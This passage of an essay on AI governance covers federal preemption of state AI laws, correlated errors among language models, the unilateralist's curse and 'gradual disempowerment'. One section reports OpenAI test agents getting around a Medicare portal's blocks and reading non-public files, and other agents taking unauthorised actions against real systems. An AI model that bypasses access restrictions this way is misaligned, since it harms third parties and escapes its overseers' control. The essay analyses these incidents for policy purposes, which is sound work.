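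Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the panel that states were testing approaches that Congress could build on. In Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026), the lawyer Gabe Maldoff argues that the European Union's more centralised method cannot keep pace with AI, and that the states' haphazard one has produced some of the most innovative laws. He also concedes that under the states' method, people's protection depends on where they live. His claim about speed is fair, but a quick new law corrects an error only if legislators later find out whether it worked.

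The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the president's order. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws. Keith says the bill's preemption provision runs for three years. Fiefia called that "a lifetime in AI" and objected that the provision would leave states unable to respond to new risks.

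The timing partly supports his complaint. None of the panellists was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. If the bill passed at the start of 2028, a three-year freeze would last until 2031. During that period, states would receive the first evidence from audits and incident reports but could not use it to write stronger duties. States without such laws could not adopt the ones that had worked. However, a temporary freeze would do less lasting damage than permanent preemption, and Congress could use the evidence itself.

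Trahan's proposal would avoid this problem by setting a federal floor that overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. It would not give Schruers his single standard, because states could still add different requirements. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. A law that requires reports within 72 hours may not be more protective than one that allows 15 days, because a rushed report may contain less useful information.

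The National Governors Association proposed another division of authority on 22 November. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern how people use AI in areas that states already regulate. This division fits what each level of government can learn. States can compare hiring rules because different employers operate under them, but they can learn little by comparing rules for a model that is the same everywhere.

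The weakness of the governors' plan is that it assigns frontier risks to a federal government that has not yet legislated on them. California and New York already partly address this by allowing their officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's rule. The Senate's version of the Illinois law did the same, provided the federal rule also required comparable audits. These provisions would let the federal government take over without a period in which nobody had to report incidents.

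## AI mistakes that are shared or cross borders

American states can learn little from comparing their frontier AI laws, because those laws all apply to the same few products. Other governments have a similar problem, because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models and people use them almost everywhere. The case for having many governments assumes that their mistakes are independent and affect only their own territory. AI can make either assumption false, with quite different effects.

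### Ten governments and one mistake

Suppose ten governments must each decide whether to allow a new use of AI. Allowing it would be a mistake, and each government has a 0.2 chance of making it. Write n for the number of governments and p for each one's chance of error. If they decide independently and the harm stays local, the chance that all ten get it wrong is

p^n = 0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Independence stands for governments that use different evidence, advisers and technology, so that one government's error does not make another's more likely. Local harm stands for a product whose damage does not spread beyond the people who use it. Under these assumptions, at least one government almost certainly gets it right, and the others have an example to copy.

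Now suppose that with probability c = 0.3, something the governments share decides for all of them. It might be a flawed safety study that they have all read, or an AI adviser that they all consult. This common cause is wrong as often as a single government is. The rest of the time they decide independently, as before. The chance that all ten err becomes

cp + (1 − c)p^n = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2^10 ≈ 0.06

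which is almost 600,000 times higher. Each government still errs a fifth of the time, so anyone who studied one government at a time would notice no difference. Adding governments would not help either, because the chance would still be 0.06 with a hundred of them.

If the governments are independent but any one mistake harms everyone, the chance of harm is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

compared with 0.2 if a single, equally careful authority decides. Here the harm is something like an escaped pathogen, which does not stop at the border of the country that released it.

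A shared source of error is less harmful when mistakes spread, because ten governments that often decide as one have fewer separate chances to make the mistake. The risk falls from 0.89 to 0.68. It falls much further if the governments judge separately but allow the new use only when at least six approve.

| How the decision is made | Bad outcome | Independent errors | Common cause with probability 0.3 |
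|---|---|---|---|
| Each government decides, and harm stays local | All ten suffer | 0.0000001 | 0.06 |
| Each government decides, and harm spreads | Everyone suffers | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Six of the ten must approve | Everyone suffers | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| One authority decides | Everyone suffers | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When harm spreads, having many governments is a problem because each can act alone. Ten separate judgements are still valuable, as long as the governments accept being outvoted and don't all overlook the same things.

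### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying AI from different companies may not keep governments' judgements separate, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing at random would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

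Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or were built on the same base. A careful buyer could avoid using such models together. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after allowing for these similarities, and few buyers would choose a less accurate model to avoid shared mistakes.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met might choose the same one. If the official answer is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. The 60 per cent figure therefore does not measure how much the models have in common internally, but it does suggest that asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems.

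*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example closer to government. When models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

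Shared mistakes also matter for inspection. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to have "many legitimate centers of oversight", but these centres may themselves use AI to check AI. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. They used five fairly small models, each with two styles of prompt, which gave them ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

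n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the result above 1/ρ, or about five. The formula measures how much independent information the judges provide and does not predict how often their majority will be right.

The leading models were more accurate but less independent. Three of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about the same as among three models from Google. By the same formula, the three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading and smaller models were almost uncorrelated, at 0.07, so a mixed panel gave much more independent information. It was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models voting alone, at 91.5 per cent against 93.3. A regulator might reasonably accept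 that loss to reduce the risk that all the models make the same mistake.

The estimates for the leading models rest on only about 30 errors each, so a few wrong labels could change them substantially. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to a tenth of the labels barely affected their result for the ten smaller judges. But those judges made far more errors, so this finding offers little reassurance about the leading models.

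Correlations between pairs of models also cannot show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer four equally common types of question. In the first case, all three fail on one type, and a different model fails on each of the others. In the second, no model fails on one type, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time, and any given pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second.

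In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this point in general and measures joint failures directly. He gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted. That is 5.2 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The similarity to the 0.06 in the example is a coincidence, but both involve occasional cases in which all fail together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. A few faulty answer keys could also explain part of the excess, since they would make all 67 models look wrong.

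### Similar ideas

Governments need varied proposals as well as correct answers, because they cannot learn from experiments nobody thinks to try. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. Different models' responses to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an identical motto.

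Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity score was 0.70 to 0.72. This made the original effect smaller but did not eliminate it, as pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

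Both teams found that models asked for a metaphor about time usually compare it to a river. In the newer study, 80.5 per cent of responses did so. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither team measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by rewording the request, so a government that wanted unusual proposals could probably get some by asking for them.

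All these experiments tested models, but governments can overrule a model's advice and can find mistakes through their own statistics, courts and citizens' complaints. A shared source also has one advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw can correct it for everyone at once, whereas governments withdrew thalidomide country by country. Still, the results are good evidence that a government cannot gain much independence just by choosing a different supplier from its neighbour.

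### The unilateralist's curse

The 0.89 in the example illustrates the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one thinks the benefits are greater and cools the whole planet. This can happen even if no country is selfish or biased, because some honest estimates of the benefits will be too high and the country with the highest estimate acts.

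In their model, a project has a true value V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each country's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the country acts if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that a given country wrongly acts is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of N countries does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as in the example. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, p is about 0.16. With four countries, the project goes ahead about half the time. With twenty, it goes ahead 97 per cent of the time.

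Adding judges usually makes the average estimate more accurate, but it also makes the highest estimate more extreme. A majority vote works better because the decision depends on the middle estimates.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a good project needs everyone's consent. If each of ten governments has a 0.2 chance of wrongly rejecting a useful treaty and any one of them can block it, the treaty fails 89 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem for efforts to control dangerous technology through unanimous agreement. National laws can stop a reckless laboratory inside one country, but the project may then go ahead in whichever country views it most favourably.

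Countries could reduce the risk by sharing their evidence, voting, or requiring a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, four countries do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1 rather than 0. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues similarly that whether the curse arises in collective action depends on the participants. This is right in theory, but one careless participant is enough to cause the harm. The model also assumes that everyone wants the common good. A company that expects to profit, or a state that fears falling behind, has another reason to act.

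*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has mostly helped people. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support making everyone conform. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access presumably thought he should not. A majority vote of Europe's rulers would probably also have suppressed Pierre Bayle's dictionary. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right balance.

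The argument for letting people act alone is much stronger when others can limit or undo the results. Readers could ignore or refute Bayle after he published. But in 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England because he thought they could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could reverse his decision.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

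In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, without permission. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to trace what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier runs. On 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, the company reported it in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. The agency responsible for the portal noticed the email a day later, and the prime minister's office heard about a week after that.

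OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has told more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten rounds of testing (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

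These incidents contradict Brandeis's assumption that experiments can be run without putting other jurisdictions at risk. Australians had no say in how an American company ran its tests, and they could not have avoided the risk by refusing its products, because this model was not yet on sale. One company's mistake also affected many jurisdictions at once. California's SB 53 probably would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

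OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. Governments cannot learn from harms in other countries if the victims don't know about them.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about severe harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effects of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". The breach also doesn't show that a world regulator would have done better, because the mistake happened inside one company and a regulator might have missed it too.

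Some correction followed, partly because a foreign government complained. OpenAI apologised in October and is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company now monitors training in real time and had told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). This is the company's own account, but if accurate, 48 hours is a large improvement on twelve weeks. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) suggests that the breach may also lead Australia to toughen the AI laws it plans for 2027.

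Most governments that, like Australia's, have no leading AI developer in their jurisdiction have little power over how companies build and test models. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as evaluating models and reporting incidents, but only 22 per cent of provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to evaluate their models.

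Good rules can cross borders as well. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether the EU's rules will protect people elsewhere. One view is that companies can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, one strict jurisdiction with a large enough market could make a model safer for everyone. More governments would then increase the chance that at least one imposed good rules.

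### When comparison comes too late

Error correction between governments was usually slow even when it worked. Thalidomide stayed on sale in West Germany for four years. China endorsed household farming 21 years after Anhui first tried it, and kept its one-child policy for thirty years after starting a two-child trial in Yicheng. Countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons 29 years after the Montreal Protocol.

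AI companies replace their products much faster. In June 2026 Chen counted GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok-4.3 among the leading models. By September Hossain and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 from the same three companies. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved, but evidence about a company's latest model can be out of date within months. Even a law that Australia passed on the first day of 2027 would come more than six months after the Medicare breach.

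The speed of adoption matters most when every country adopts a technology at once. Suppose a technology's harm takes four years to appear. If ten countries adopt it one year apart, about half will have it when the harm first appears, and the rest can still refuse it. If all ten adopt it in the same month, they will all have it years before anyone sees the harm.

Thalidomide was closer to the first case. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in America almost three years after its launch in West Germany, so Frances Kelsey had to delay approval for only 14 months before the evidence arrived. If the drug had gone on sale everywhere on the same day, her delay would have protected far fewer people, because the first clear evidence would still have been years away. An AI developer can release a model in most countries on the same day. Releasing it in stages would give later countries some of the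 advantage Kelsey had, but their people would have to wait for its benefits, and every government would prefer another to go first.

Comparing countries' policies can fail to prevent irreversible harm, even when the evidence arrives quickly. Australia needed a warning about rabbits before wild ones were released there in 1859, because discovering the mistake afterwards could not undo it. Once a developer has published a model's files, people can keep copies that no later decision can reliably recall. If a mistake could destroy civilisation, as Nick Bostrom fears, nobody might be left to learn from it. For such risks, governments have to rely on predictions, small tests and near misses.

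Current reporting rules are poorly suited to AI mistakes that are shared or cross borders. Schwab and colleagues found no general duty in their sample to report near misses, no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no special route for harm that would be irreversible. Earlier research comparing SB 53 with the EU's AI Act found the same gaps.

Fast-moving technology can also be quick to correct. A company can change a model within days, while China took several years to reorganise its farms even after its leaders began to tolerate the change. But this speed helps only if someone notices the problem, the company wants to fix it, and the harm has not already spread beyond the company's control.

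### Local, slow and reversible harms

Supporters of many governments can accept all of this and still reply that most AI mistakes are nothing like an escaped pathogen. Many are local, slow and reversible, which leaves time to compare results and change course. Anton Leicht, a critic of attempts by smaller powers to regulate frontier development, thinks these governments can achieve more by regulating how people use AI. The reply is persuasive for some kinds of harm and not for others:

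| Example | Where the harm falls | How soon it appears | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong advice about one country's law | Mostly in that country | Case by case | Often, through an appeal or a correction |
| Hiring software wrongly rejects applicants | Mostly in one labour market | Months or years, if someone collects the data | Partly, through compensation and new rules |
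| AI makes people's ideas and writing more alike | Wherever people rely on similar models | Slowly | Perhaps, if people keep other sources of ideas |
| An agent enters a foreign government's computer system | Abroad | Almost twelve weeks before notification in the Medicare case | Mostly, if it does no lasting damage |
| A model produces sexual images of children | Wherever people use the model or share the images | Sometimes quickly | The developer can change the model, but cannot recall every image |
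| AI helps someone release a dangerous pathogen | Potentially everywhere | Perhaps only after an outbreak begins | No |

Having many governments is most useful for the first two examples, because they can try different rules for legal advice or hiring and see which work better, as researchers may be able to do with Connecticut's law. The last two need safeguards before anyone uses the model. For sexual images, Schwab and colleagues note that the developer's training data and safety measures determine what the model can produce, no matter how many countries later ban making such images.

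Even local harms can have a shared source. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 employers ranked people independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different AI models, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. But a good applicant whom one model wrongly rejected would often have been rejected by others too, so moving to another employer, or another state, would protect them less than it seems.

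In another of their simulations, employers hired the best-suited people when they used the newest models. These models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but they were accurate enough to make up for it. A government that insisted on a variety of models regardless of their accuracy could therefore make hiring worse.

Slow harms are harder to judge because the people needed for comparison may change too. To test whether AI models are less original than people, researchers need answers that people wrote without AI. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

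## Exit when governments no longer need people

Leaving a country puts pressure on its government only if the government loses something it wanted to keep. In the past, governments lost workers, taxpayers and soldiers when people left. If AI comes to supply labour, revenue and force, people may still be free to leave, but their own government will have less reason to mind, and other governments will have less reason to take them in.

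### Why rulers minded

Hirschman (1978) points out in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that several eighteenth-century writers, among them the Scottish economist James Steuart, shared Montesquieu's hope that movable wealth would restrain rulers. Adam Smith observed that a landowner cannot take his land abroad, whereas the owner of other capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and will move it if tax inspectors harass him. In 1778 the former French minister Turgot applied the argument to people, hoping that the ease of emigrating to America would oblige Europe's governments to be just.

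Governments can respond to departures by giving people reasons to stay, but they can also lock them in. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 of every thousand Irish residents emigrated each year, and politicians feared for the country's survival. In 1958 they accepted, without opposition, an economic plan meant to encourage people to stay. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman was unsure how much was due to the plan and how much to Britain's weakening economy. East Germany was also losing residents in the late 1950s, and it built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving.

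Hirschman also mentions an older theory that plentiful land and scarce workers encourage slavery, because free workers could leave to farm for themselves. Being needed therefore gave people bargaining power only where rulers could not easily stop them from leaving.

### East Germany

Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people moved from East to West Germany, out of an East German population of around 18 million. Roughly half were under 25, and many were doctors, engineers or skilled workers. Over 30,000 left in July 1961. On 13 August the East German government closed the border in Berlin.

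East German guards shot people who tried to cross the border, but the government did not want to keep everyone. From 1964 it let pensioners visit the West, and it rarely minded if they stayed, since West Germany would then pay their pensions. It also let West Germany buy the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners. The government thus kept the people whose work it needed and released many who cost it money or made trouble.

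Releasing troublemakers fits Hirschman's argument that exit can weaken voice. In his 1978 article he cites a study of Italy before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. He also suggests that emigration may have made it safer for European governments to extend the vote to those who stayed, because so many of the discontented had gone. If this conjecture is right, exit also strengthened voice by helping more people gain the vote.

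In East Germany in 1989, departures set off protest. Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria from 11 September, and some 25,000 had left that way by the end of the month. Over the year, about 340,000 people, or 2 per cent of East Germany's population, moved to West Germany. Each departure showed those who remained that others were unhappy too, and hospitals and factories lost staff they could not replace. Some of the first demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they wanted to leave, and others began to chant "we're staying here". On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the security forces did not shoot. The government opened the Wall a month later.

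In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that events in East Germany were more complex than his usual model, in which people either leave or complain. The Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack had already pointed out that the events contradicted this model. When Hirschman visited Leipzig in 1992, activists explained "we're staying here" in two ways. It meant that they would stay although they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them. The second meaning was a threat to a government that habitually expelled its critics. The sociologist Steven Pfaff also treats the interaction between departures and protest as central to the revolution (Pfaff, 2006, *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*).

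East Germans had an unusual advantage, because West Germans spoke their language and West Germany treated them as its own citizens. Few people who want to leave a country have a richer one willing to accept them all. East Germany was also unusually vulnerable, since it had little claim to exist as a separate nation if its people could join the other one.

The East German government's fall also depended on who supplied its soldiers. In June 1953 hundreds of thousands of East Germans went on strike or demonstrated, and Soviet tanks crushed the uprising. At least 55 people died. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept the Soviet troops in their barracks, so the government had to rely on East German police and soldiers, who might have had relatives in the crowd.

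### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Soviet tanks gave the East German government force that did not depend on its own people's consent. AI might give every government that kind of force, as well as revenue and administration that do not depend on its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

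They start by claiming that governments serve people partly for explicit reasons, such as elections, and partly for an implicit one, which they suspect may matter more: governments need people to run the economy, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Dictators need them too. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped to make European states more responsive, since rulers who wanted money and soldiers had to bargain for them. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it.

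| What states have needed | How people could withhold it | What AI might supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes | Strike, emigrate or hide their wealth | Labour, and profits to tax |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or join a revolt | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Officials and judges | Delay, leak or use their discretion | Drafting, interpreting and applying the law |

A made-up example shows the effect on public spending. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of what people produce, and spending 10 on their schools and health raises their output by 40. The government gets 12 back in tax, so even a selfish ruler would spend the money. If AI does most of the work and the same spending raises people's output by only 10, the government gets 3 back. A government that cares about its people, or fears losing their votes, may still spend the 10, but it no longer has a financial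 reason to.

This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains on its rivals, and a ministry that does the same saves money. Kulveit and colleagues think these choices would reinforce each other across the economy, culture and the state. For instance, companies that profit from AI could use the money to lobby against limits on it. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worse one, they cannot compete for land, energy or food with AI systems that use these resources more productively.

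The main real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. They have less need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* uses this comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after their people (*Position*, 2026). It weakens its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are fairly rich countries whose governments provide many citizens with jobs, subsidies and health care. They more plausibly show that a rich state can keep people comfortable without letting them choose their government. Political scientists also disagree about how far oil itself prevents democracy, since many oil states were autocracies before they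 found oil.

### Votes and constitutional rights

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will still have the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct redistribution towards people who lose their jobs.

Retired people are good evidence for this reply. Most no longer work or fight, yet the mostly rich countries of the OECD spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. East Germany's government was glad to see pensioners leave, whereas politicians in democracies compete for pensioners' votes. But pensioners depend on a society that still needs workers. They have children who work, and today's workers want the government to keep its pension promises because they expect to retire themselves. Pensioners show that a minority can keep its influence after it stops working, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if nearly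 everyone stopped.

Voters also can't correct mistakes they don't know about. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares such systems to an imperial secretariat, which leaves the emperor on his throne but controls what he hears. Recipients had to prove Robodebt's calculations wrong, so their complaints had little effect on ministers. The paper claims that a human bureaucracy would have collapsed much sooner under the complaints. This is a guess, and human officials designed the scheme and ignored warnings about it. An ordinary court case also stopped the scheme, and a royal commission investigated it after a change of government. But it took more than four years to end a fairly crude program.

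It is similarly unclear who would enforce constitutional rights. Leibo and colleagues list several reasons why people follow rules they disagree with: they accept the process as legitimate, the state can force them to comply, powerful groups benefit from the rules, or the practice is established. If powerful people no longer needed a productive population, they would benefit less from a constitution that protected it, and AI would make force easier to use. The rights would then depend mostly on legitimacy and habit. These can last a long time, but they would protect people less than if the government also feared strikes and mutinies.

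The British monarchy shows how far formal and real power can separate. Parliament's bills still need royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Citizens could end up in the same position, formally sovereign but with nothing to decide. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and a revolution drove out James II. The public might fight too if it had as much to lose.

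Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment in general for describing feedback loops that only make things worse and societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. They may react to the expectation of advanced AI before it arrives, and the resulting conflicts could be among AI's most serious effects. The criticism is fair, and 1989 is a good example of how suddenly a passive population can act. But that doesn't show the opposition would win. East Germans also rose up in 1953, and lost to an army that did not depend on them.

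### Who would own the machines

The most direct objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The critic expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, but doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves lose control if their AI advisers told them the truth. The critic guesses that a world in which AI does what it is told and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals. The tenfold figure is weak evidence, since it comes from rough notes written after a couple of days' reading, but the objection is a strong one to the claim that "humanity" would lose power.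 It makes little difference to the value of exit, because a government controlled by fifty people with obedient machines would need the rest of the population no more than a government controlled by machines would.

Falling demand for labour need not make workers poor, at least at first. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), wages in a competitive economy can rise while labour's share of income falls. If output per worker goes from 100 to 300 while workers' share drops from 60 to 40 per cent, average pay doubles from 60 to 120. But workers' pay then makes up less of the tax base, so the government could depend less on workers even as they become richer.

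Ownership would protect most people only if it were widely spread, and at present it is not. In the United States, the wealthiest 10% of households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households. Norway is the usual counterexample. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen, and remains a healthy democracy. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes its people heavily. Its experience supports setting up taxes and public funds early, while voters still have enough power to insist on them.

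Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution "shifts the burden" from the economy to the state. A worker whose government turns against her can support herself with her wages and may withhold her taxes, but someone who lives on a government payment can do neither. Private capital gives more independence, but its owner relies on courts and police to protect it. If they fail, an owner who can't work has nothing to fall back on.

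Rivalry between states could also make the taxes harder to collect. Hirschman noted that capital flight, which Montesquieu had welcomed as a restraint on tyrants, often blocked taxes on the rich and other social reforms in Hirschman's own time. Small countries were the most exposed, since a wealthy person in a very large one had fewer places to go. A data centre, like Smith's landed estate, is hard to move once it is built, but its owner can choose where to build the next one. Exit might therefore still discipline governments, to the benefit of the companies that own the AI.

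### What rivalry between states would reward

Early modern rulers competed by raising armies, which gave some bargaining power to the people who paid for and fought in them. If military and economic strength came to depend mainly on chips, electricity and AI models, the same competition would reward whoever had the most of those. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which kept people in charge of defence and the economy would fall behind those that handed more authority to AI. The most powerful countries might then be the ones whose people had the least influence. They cite MacInnes and others, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

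Official policy gives some support to this fear. According to Jedlička, the American administration sees its AI industry as critical to staying ahead and keeping military dominance, and the Chinese state is spending heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. President Trump also opposes state AI laws partly because he fears losing a race with China. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to see each safety measure as helping its rival, whether or not the measure would slow its own progress.

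The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* thinks that leaders could avoid this trap because there are so few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that two states each gain 3 a year if both are cautious and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if a state that races knows its rival will race in every later year, caution pays when

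3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that the rivalry continues for another year on the same terms. The left side is the expected gain from staying cautious, and the right side is a single year's advantage followed by a permanent race. Caution is stable if δ is at least 0.5. If it takes an extra year to discover that the other side is racing, δ must be at least about 0.71.

The critic's argument therefore depends on whether states can detect a race quickly and whether they expect to go on dealing with each other as equals. A state that thinks one year's lead in AI could settle the contest for good will set δ very low, so the threat of later retaliation will matter little to it. Even states that both want caution have to agree on terms, and each will hold out for terms that favour itself.

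Arms control has a mixed record. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now, largely because Washington and Moscow negotiated limits that each could check, for example by counting missile silos from satellites, and then the Cold War ended. But after signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI falls somewhere in between, because the buildings and power supply of a large data centre are hard to hide, but satellites cannot show what its owner is training inside it.

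States may also have selfish reasons for caution. A ruler has little use for a weapon that might disobey him, and a general who cannot predict what his AI will do may prefer an older system that he understands. Competition discourages carelessness when the failures are obvious and fall on the careless state. It does much less to prevent failures that appear later, or that harm everyone, since the careless state would then suffer no more than its rivals.

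### Communities under one governing AI

If one AI governed everyone, there would be no race between states, but there would also be nowhere to escape to. A Huguenot who reached Berlin in 1685 had left the territory Louis XIV controlled. Someone who moved between two communities under a governing AI would remain under its control, like a person moving between provinces of a tolerant empire, and could move only because the AI kept the border open.

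Edward Gibbon wrote in *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776) that the subject of a modern tyrant could flee to another country, but Rome had filled the known world, which became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. Rome let its provinces keep many of their own laws and customs, and people moved freely between them, but this did little to protect someone the emperor wanted dead.

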